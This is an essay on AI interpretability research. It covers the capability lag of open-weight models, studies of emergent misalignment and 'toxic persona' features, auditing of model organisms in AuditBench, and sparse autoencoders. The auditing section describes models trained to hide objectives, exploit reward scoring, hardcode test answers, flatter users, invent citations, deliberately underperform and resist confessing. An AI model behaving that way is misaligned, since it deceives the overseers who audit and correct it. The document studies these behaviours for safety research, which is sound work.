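Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months.

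The method is lenient towards open models, counting one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated versions of the data. If Epoch instead requires its best estimate for the open model to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

The real gap may be larger still. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, since some testers use open models through outside hosting services that may run them badly. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports that the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven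 months since DeepSeek released R1. It describes the index as incomplete because the tests use simple, standard set-ups, whereas developers train their models to work inside particular coding tools.

Epoch's scores also allow a comparison with the closed models whose internals companies have described in public.

| Model | Released | Weights | ECI | Company study of its internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
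| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Closed | 127.6 | Attribution graphs |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | November 2024 | Closed | 129.4 | Emergent misalignment, in GPT-4o |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Closed | 149.9 | J-lens |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 155.3 | J-lens readings from an audit |
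| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 | |

Small differences mean little here, and the uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap almost entirely. But the range for gpt-oss-120b is entirely above those for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Academics can therefore download a model at least as capable as the ones whose internals Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2025.

Outsiders can't download models with the newest few months of capability or models that companies have not released. A wait of a few months is short for a scientist studying a general mechanism but too long for someone who wants to catch a dangerous model before its release.

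### Emergent misalignment inside and outside OpenAI

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example behaves badly in many areas. Outsiders and a company have both studied it, with different access to models. Comparing their results could show whether open and closed models also work alike inside.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned on code with deliberate security flaws, gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and did not see any of the model's activations. Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, thinks the model is most likely playing a role. Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing about an interview with him, explains that the model seemed to make sense of the bad code by taking on the persona of someone who would want to write it.

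*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, showed that emergent misalignment also occurs in other conditions, including in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. According to Qureshi, one such model's written reasoning included a statement that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

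The OpenAI team then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. The search rested on the idea, described in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), that a model learns from its training text to act like many types of people, some helpful and honest, others careless or misleading. If fine-tuning on bad code strengthens one of the unpleasant types, the change should show up in the model's features.

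The usual way to look for such a change is to run the model before and after fine-tuning on the same prompts, use a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features, and rank the features by how much stronger or weaker they have become. This only finds candidates. To test them, researchers steer the model, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

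x′ = x + αv

As before, x is the activations and v is the feature's direction. The researchers choose the number α. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. If the feature causes the bad behaviour, strengthening it should make a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it should make a misaligned model behave better.

OpenAI's preprint *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the feature that most strongly steered the original GPT-4o towards misalignment. The researchers had trained their autoencoder on the base model, the version before training as an assistant, using text from GPT-4o's own training data. In that text, quotations from morally questionable characters activated the feature most. In a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations, it responded to attempts to get round a model's safeguards, especially those that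 tried to give the assistant a new character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some features, several of them related to answering questions or giving advice, protect against emergent misalignment. Strengthening these features makes a misaligned model behave better, but many of them have little power to make a normal model behave badly, whereas the persona features can do both.

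In August 2026 a group at the University of Bonn tested this account on four open-weight models (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They compared the models' features before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to get round safeguards, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single features in normal models, up to 62 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When they steered misaligned models the other way, the rate fell almost to its original level.

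The two groups agree on the main points. Both found features that represent a bad character, used them to turn the behaviour on and off, and found that features tied to the helpful assistant counteract the behaviour. The Bonn group also searched a million web documents from an open collection of training text for material that activates the features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. OpenAI found similar material in its private data. Other work on open-weight models includes *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025 by Edward Turner and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, and an analysis of misaligned persona features by Andy Arditi, which is listed on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature dictionaries.

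Vetter and colleagues set out to test an explanation that OpenAI had already published, so they knew what kind of feature to look for. Their study shows that open models were enough to confirm it, which is a good result for open research. It is harder to say whether anyone would have found the explanation without OpenAI's work, but someone might well have, since the method needs only a model's weights and a feature dictionary.

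Only OpenAI could check whether GPT-4o itself contains the feature, compare its base version with the finished assistant, or search the text it was trained on. An outsider who finds the same mechanism in four open models has a reason to expect it in the next GPT model, but can't measure how strong it is there or tell whether OpenAI's later training has removed it.

Even with its access, OpenAI did not establish where the feature comes from, either, because a document can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. To find out, someone would have to remove the stories about villains from the training text, retrain the model and see whether the feature still forms. University researchers could try this on a small scale with a fully open model, much as Biderman and colleagues changed the pronouns in Pythia's training text. So on this question, an outsider with an open training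 record could do a better experiment than anyone who only looks at GPT-4o's activations.

### When to expect a finding to carry over

Emergent misalignment is also a favourable case for transfer. All large language models learn from human writing, which includes many villains. If the persona features come from that shared material, it isn't surprising that they appear in models from different developers. Behaviour that depends on one company's private training is less likely to carry over. For example, Anthropic's J-lens showed "unsafe" in response to a dangerous dose of Tylenol only after Claude's training as an assistant, so the internal response might well differ in a model with different assistant training.

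Researchers also can't treat the open models as a fair sample. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that people build models to serve research or commercial interests, not to cover the range of possible models. Four models may give the same result because their designs and training text are similar. The paper recommends collections such as Pythia, whose developers controlled the training conditions, and says the field needs more of them. It acknowledges that filling this gap would probably take large-scale coordination between institutions in several sectors.

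When outsiders choose a stand-in for a frontier model, its attention design may matter more than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models and found that the design of the attention heads predicted the shape of a circuit better than the number of weights did. In the older design, every head computes its own keys and values, the lists of numbers that determine which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values, which makes the model cheaper to run. In the models that shared them, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, stayed the same across inputs, and failed cleanly when the researchers removed those heads. In models with the older design, circuits were spread out, varied with the input and were hard to disable.

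Six models is a small sample, and models with different attention designs usually differ in other ways too. But if the result is right, a small model with the same attention design as Claude could be a better guide to Claude than a large one with a different design. Outsiders would then gain a lot if a company disclosed just its model's attention design, which would reveal much less than giving them access to the model's activations. Companies may still refuse, since they treat such facts as trade secrets.

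Some findings don't even hold across different inputs to the same model. Haklay and colleagues rechecked an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous word. In 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. The earlier description may suit the narrow task those researchers studied. Researchers would need to find out how widely it applies within Pythia before applying it to a frontier model.

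### Auditors with and without internals

An auditor has to find a flaw without knowing what it is, but doesn't need to explain a mechanism completely. Researchers compare auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scores its answers, and then to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated the model without being told the objective found it. The exercise shows that auditors can uncover a model's hidden objective. It doesn't show how much the activations helped, because the teams' access to the training data also differed, and a team that can search the data may find evidence of the objective there. Four teams is also a very small sample, and people who have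 learned the answer can't repeat a blind test. In another 2025 exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the same investigation many times. Sheshadri and colleagues, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, the training programme MATS and the University of Freiburg, started with copies of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it.

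They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One used only examples of models not confessing. The other also penalised confessions and worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In every set-up it could chat with the model, and in all but one it had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. It made 16 attempts at each of the 56 models with each tool, or 896 per tool.

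| What the agent had in addition to chat | Needs internals | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with varied prompts from a second model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Records of a standard automated audit | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

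The three best tools make the model produce text in unusual ways. They have it continue raw text, write the user's next message, or continue an answer whose first words the agent has chosen. These tools helped a great deal when a second model supplied many different prompts, but barely helped when the agent had to invent its own.

The value of tools that read or change activations depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. Against the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for the document models and 3.8 for the conversation models. Conversation models with the stronger training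 were the hardest targets, and no tool of any kind beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

In one case, internals helped the agent discover that some models had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts on a document model. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight attempts. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, but in 15 with each of two of the tools that need no internals.

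In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering models towards honesty, by contrast, often made them admit to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

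These results count against the simple argument that auditors need activations because behavioural tests will miss what a model hides, but they don't show that activations are useless. Haiku 4.5 was a small model for its time, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may make more use of the same evidence. The tools did not include the J-lens, which came later. Most importantly, all the flaws came from short, narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and readable part of a model. They may therefore be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually during ordinary training.

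The scoring also differs from a real audit. It allows ten guesses, which is generous, and doesn't penalize wrong ones. Because every model had a planted flaw, the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a flaw in a sound model.

Outsiders can learn much more from a closed model without seeing its activations if the company allows more than ordinary chat. Raw text completion and control over the opening words of the model's reply don't reveal activations, so a company could offer them with much less risk to its weights than sharing activations would pose. Because the AuditBench models are public, any university group with enough hardware can also try to disprove this result with a better white-box tool.

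### Claims that hold up and tests for the rest

Outsiders have discovered important behaviour in a closed model using only fine-tuning and outputs, and have confirmed a company's explanation on open models, so serious work on such questions does not have to happen inside the companies. But open models cannot replace access to closed ones, because studying an open model cannot show whether a particular closed model contains a particular mechanism, which a regulator would want to know before a release. It is still unclear whether activations would help an auditor answer that question better than good behavioural tests.

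A fair test would need a recent closed model and auditors randomly assigned to different levels of access, with the same time, computing power and information about the training data. One group would have only chat access, a second would also have the best black-box tools from AuditBench, and a third would have those tools plus activations. The developer would supply several versions of the model, including some with no planted flaw, and at least some of the flaws should have developed over a long period of training. The organisers would count false accusations as well as correct findings. Automated investigators could repeat the test often enough for a reliable answer, and a few human teams could check that the agents aren't missing something obvious.

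Testing whether findings carry over would require much less of a company. University researchers could work out a mechanism on open models, then publish a prediction about a closed one, such as how far its rate of misaligned answers will fall when the matching feature is suppressed. The company would run the experiment itself and release only the rate. Twenty such predictions, including the failures, would give a much better idea of which findings transfer than the current handful of successes. Most of those successes began with a company that already knew the answer for its own model.

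## Who proposes, scales and checks a method

The studies of emergent misalignment inside and outside OpenAI relied on dictionaries of features, which researchers usually make with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Company teams, academics and independent researchers have all worked on SAEs, so the method's history shows how they divide the work and who notices problems.

In an SAE, an encoder estimates the feature strengths f from a model's activations x, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activations as x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

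loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Total strength is a substitute for the number of active features, which researchers would prefer to penalise. As Barez and colleagues explain, that number doesn't respond to small changes in a feature's strength, so training can't use it to determine which way to adjust.

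Suppose a model has only two activations, with values (3, 4) at the word "keys". The dictionary contains three features, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). λ is 1.

| Strengths | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = 3, f₂ = 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| f₃ = 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| f₃ = 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Training favours one feature over two, as intended. But it also favours a strength of 4.5 when the correct value is 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs tried to remove it.

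### From photographs to GPT-4

The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images into sums of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, and the patterns matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. Signal-processing engineers worked on similar dictionaries. According to Barez and colleagues, the older methods usually searched for the right combination of patterns for each input separately, which is too slow for the activations of a modern language model. An SAE's encoder estimates how strongly each pattern is present in a single step.

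Academics had also applied dictionary learning to language before 2023, for example in a 2018 study of word senses published in a journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, a group with members at EleutherAI and Apollo Research, trained SAEs on language models for *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They built on earlier work by one of them, Lee Sharkey, and noted that their approach resembled that of a 2021 study, which had applied dictionary learning to all the layers of a language model at once.

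Anthropic published its own version on 4 October 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) broke down the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, which Anthropic presented as better units of analysis than neurons. The outside group and Anthropic reached the method within weeks of each other, so neither can claim sole credit.

Only companies could then scale the method to closed models, because this required access to the models' internals. In May 2024 Anthropic described dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million features. In June OpenAI described a dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million features.

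Many other researchers then tried to improve the method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Anthropic produced two, Google DeepMind two and OpenAI one. Smaller groups led by researchers outside those companies produced the other three. OpenAI's design drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 32. One of Google DeepMind's learns a separate threshold for each feature and reports the full strength of any feature above it. Both avoid shrinkage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a progress update from this period that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

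Meanwhile, people inside and outside the companies were finding faults. Anthropic's 2023 study reported "dead" features, which almost never activate and can make up 10 to 50 per cent of a badly tuned dictionary. David Chanin and colleagues described absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where it should because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for "short" itself does. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, and often fewer than half of the features were the same. That is a serious problem for the view that the features are the model's own concepts, since those can't depend on the starting point of a separate network.

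### Tests against simpler methods

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's dictionary with, so researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. In early 2025, three groups asked whether SAEs were better than simpler methods at a task people might want to do anyway.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford, tested methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion weights, and Gemma Scope, the SAEs Google DeepMind had released for them. For two layers of each model, they took 500 concepts from the automatically written descriptions of features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. They used 144 texts per concept for training and about 72 for testing.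 Some test texts were designed to mislead by using a related word in a different sense.

The detection score was the chance that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it, so guessing earns 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The final score was the harmonic mean of these grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

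One of the simplest rivals was the difference in means:

v = (average x with the concept) − (average x without it)

Multiplying a text's activations by v gives a detection score, and adding v to the activations steers the model. The table shows results averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Uses activations | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | No | | 0.615 |
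| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | Yes | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | No | 0.914 | |

The detection result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. The score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples instead of the descriptions, so the descriptions caused much of the failure, as they acknowledge. The test was also rather easy, since counting words scored 0.914 without looking at the model. The steering result is stronger evidence, because choosing features with labelled examples didn't improve it. Prompting was easily the best way to steer the model, and any customer of a closed model can do it.

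In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark partly rebut the steering result. They used labelled data to select and describe features, and SAEs then came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. However, LoRA was well behind prompting in the original results. Their procedure also needs labelled examples of a concept, and one attraction of SAEs was that they were supposed to find concepts without them.

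Kantamneni and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks they had collected, such as whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. An ordinary probe uses a model's activations directly, while their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They hoped this would help when data was scarce or unreliable, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to learn the wrong thing.

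They imitated a researcher choosing between tools. For each task, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on one set of examples and scored it on another. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the choices. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement on average when the training set was reduced to as few as two examples or when one answer was made as rare as 5 per cent. The result was the same when they deliberately mislabelled up to half the training data and compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one.

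SAE probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. After Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, it scored 0.64. The feature represented English mentions of living rooms, although its description suggested that it represented living rooms in general.

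These results conflicted with a 2024 report by Anthropic researchers, who found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the ordinary probes in that comparison were too weak. Anthropic's SAE probes had used the highest strength each feature reached anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni's team did the same on 60 tasks, SAE probes won 19.6 per cent of the time against ordinary probes that read only the last token, up from 2.2 per cent. Once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. Kantamneni and colleagues could not settle the disagreement because they did not have Anthropic's dataset.

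Kantamneni and colleagues had published more encouraging results a few months earlier. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call the new results "substantially more negative". SAEs had repeatedly seemed to help until they looked hard for a good alternative. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

Google DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an attempt to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights. They trained probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included tricks, not seen in training, for getting round safeguards. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to find synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

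An ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. SAE probes with five or more features were almost perfect on prompts like those in training but did worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. But the SAEs were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions.

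Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority after concluding that the field had invested somewhat too much in them. They based this conclusion on one experiment, the results of Wu and Kantamneni, a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and the faults that other researchers had found. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour.

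Sam Marks of Anthropic, who had led the work on sparse feature circuits, disputed what the probing experiments showed. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, because a classifier doesn't necessarily generalise better when it depends on only a few concepts. He would count many of the results against interpretability in general, since an ordinary probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and remove the irrelevant ones. His own group had done this to stop a classifier from guessing people's professions from their gender, without using examples labelled by gender. But he conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, which made the result weaker evidence than he had thought.

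### Where the correction came from

Academics and a company both corrected the early optimism, but some of the same people were involved in both efforts. Neel Nanda took part in the Google DeepMind study and was the senior author of the MIT paper, which Kantamneni and Engels wrote in the MATS training programme. Senthooran Rajamanoharan also worked on both studies. Wu and colleagues thank Nanda for advice on choosing features. The three results are therefore less independent than their institutions suggest.

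All three groups mainly used Gemma 2 and Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected every result. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from a different group. Wu and colleagues were introducing a rival method, whereas Google DeepMind had spent years on SAEs and had little to gain from finding them disappointing, which makes its negative result especially credible.

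It is less certain whether the conclusions apply to closed models. The largest dictionary that Kantamneni and colleagues tested had about a million features, compared with 34 million in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Within the range they tested, dictionary size made little difference to the probes. In AxBench, steering by prompts worked considerably better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while the results of steering with SAEs hardly changed. If that pattern continued, SAEs would be even further behind prompts on a frontier model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

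Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that steering Claude with features involved a trade-off between controlling the model and preserving its abilities, and Wu and colleagues observed the same trade-off in Gemma. Nanda also cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Both findings agree with the results on open models, but neither shows whether an SAE on a frontier model would make a better probe. Only the model's owner can run that comparison.

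SAEs were unusually easy for outsiders to check because Google DeepMind had released trained dictionaries for open models and the alternative methods needed little computing power. The replacement models behind Anthropic's attribution graphs are much harder to test. Training a set for the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 takes about 3,844 hours on a high-end processor, according to Barez and colleagues, and few groups had used the method by 2026. The quick correction of SAEs is therefore a reason to expect errors to come to light when a company releases its tools and competing methods are easy to run. It is little evidence of how many mistakes remain in methods that outsiders lack the computing power to test, or in results that companies never publish.

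### What the shared benchmarks measure

Teams had been choosing their own tasks and alternatives, which made their results hard to compare. Two benchmarks from 2025 tried to fix this. Adam Karvonen and thirteen colleagues built one of them, SAEBench, which scores SAEs on eight measures. These include how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how often feature absorption occurs, and how well researchers can use the features to remove knowledge from a model. The knowledge-removal measure adapts the earlier, unsuccessful experiment on dangerous knowledge to test later designs.

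Nanda and two others from his team helped build SAEBench, as did Marks and Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia. The group found that improving reconstruction and sparsity, which researchers had been doing for more than a year, did not reliably make an SAE more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly tried all eight designs and found that newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

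SAEBench can rank SAEs, but a high rank doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's real features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses synthetic data, so researchers can choose the features in advance and check whether an SAE recovers them. But real activations may not have the same structure as the synthetic data.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers more methods. Aaron Mueller led the mostly academic group that built it, which included David Bau, Yonatan Belinkov, Atticus Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe. Half of the benchmark tests how well a method finds the circuit behind a behaviour, and the other half tests causal variable localisation, which means finding where a model stores a particular piece of information. In the sentence about the keys, a good method would find the place where changing "plural" to "singular" makes the model write "is". On the second task, SAE features did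 no better than ordinary neurons, and methods that learned from labelled examples did best.

The two benchmarks roughly reflect their builders' backgrounds. SAEBench came out of the SAE research community, while the other benchmark draws on causal methods that academics had used since 2020. But researchers from both communities now use the same open models and can run each other's tests, which was seldom true when they published in different places.

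### Usefulness or full understanding

The disappointment with SAEs intensified a disagreement about what interpretability is for. Supporters of ambitious interpretability want a complete account of how a model works. Some had hoped that SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list everything a model represents and confirm that none of it is dangerous. The list would have to be accurate and nearly complete, since any deception they are looking for could be in the missing part.

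Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, announced that his team had moved away from that goal. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress with proxy tasks, smaller tasks that can be tested on today's models. Success on such a task is hard to fake, whereas a plausible explanation of a feature can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. However, researchers may choose tasks that are too easy. If simple methods detect harmful requests perfectly today, an experiment on those requests can't show what interpretability would add when simple methods fail.

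Marks, at Anthropic, holds a related view. He doubts that a complete and exact account is much more valuable than a rough one, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. But he thinks researchers have often chosen tasks where it had little chance of helping. He would rather study cases where nobody can collect the right labelled data. For instance, a model might give either the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe, and the two may be the same in every available example. One reader doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

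The ambitious goal still has supporters in companies. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, defended the goal in December 2025. His group has also trained models in which most weights are zero, so that their circuits are easier to read from the start. David Bau of Northeastern University defended curiosity-driven research that month on different grounds, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful, so judging all of them by immediate results could eliminate the best ones. The disagreement exists within both companies and universities, although a company team may find it easier to change direction together, as Nanda's did.

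Both sides can cite sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as evidence. Researchers put a great deal of effort into SAEs before checking whether they beat simpler methods, which is what pragmatists warn about. Yet SAEs helped OpenAI find the features behind emergent misalignment, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have developed them for that purpose. The practical question is how long to support a method that produces interesting explanations but performs worse than simple alternatives.

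Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, think the field needs better criteria for success more than it needs new methods. Eleven of the twelve authors list a university affiliation, and the other works at Google DeepMind. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to a decision outside interpretability that they would not have made without it. They would judge research by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action works. They also want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with other interpretability methods.

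They blame the shortage of such work partly on academic rewards. A paper can be accepted for a new method without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve a score on an established benchmark, but interpretability has had no agreed score. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. That figure measures how common the problem is, not whether rewards cause it. Testing that explanation would require comparing how conferences treat practical and theoretical papers of similar quality.

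Orgad and colleagues accept Bau's case for exploratory research and do not think every project needs an immediate use. They also recognise that better rewards wouldn't give academics access to the closed models whose safety worries people most, so practical benefits for those models would remain hard to demonstrate. Negative results are also difficult to reward. Google DeepMind's team published its findings on a forum because it did not think they would make a good paper. The team could do without a paper, but a doctoral student with the same results would probably have needed one.

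## Whether shared tools make outsiders less dependent on the companies

Google DeepMind gave away trained SAEs, so other groups could check whether its confidence in them was justified without paying to train their own. To study a model's internals, a university group also needs software that can read and change activations, a computer with enough memory to hold the model, and a way to search through millions of features. Large companies build this equipment for their own staff. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon for experiments on large models. Outsiders can now get free tools for most of the same jobs, although some come from the companies.

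### Who builds the tools and who pays for them

TransformerLens, a software library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, lets researchers read or change activations at ready-made points in GPT-style language models. NNsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, does a similar job for any network written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two on a model with eight billion weights. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model and NNsight took 6, probably because TransformerLens first converts the weights to a standard format. Once the model was loaded, activation patching took about a third of a second with either library.

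SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, belongs to Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). David Chanin, who described feature absorption, develops it.

Gemma Scope saves researchers the cost of training their own SAEs. Google DeepMind released the first collection in 2024, with SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the collection to five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and adds transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. Researchers can use it to follow a calculation from one layer to the next, whereas an SAE lists the features present at one point.

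Neuronpedia puts such features on a website, where anyone can search them, see which texts activate them and steer a model without owning any hardware. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023 from OpenAI's data and code on GPT-2's neurons. For a while it was a game, and Lin recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. He ended the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question.

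| Tool | What it provides | Who builds it | Known support |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Access to activations in GPT-style models | Nanda and Bloom | |
| SAELens | Training and use of SAEs | Decode Research, mainly David Chanin | Decode Research |
| NNsight | Experiments on any PyTorch network | Northeastern University | National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy |
| NDIF | Shared computers that run NNsight experiments | Northeastern University, with a supercomputing centre in Illinois | National Science Foundation |
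| Neuronpedia | Features, graphs and steering in a web browser | Johnny Lin and Decode Research | Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Anthropic and others |
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs for open models | Two Anthropic fellows, later with outside developers | Anthropic's fellowship programme |
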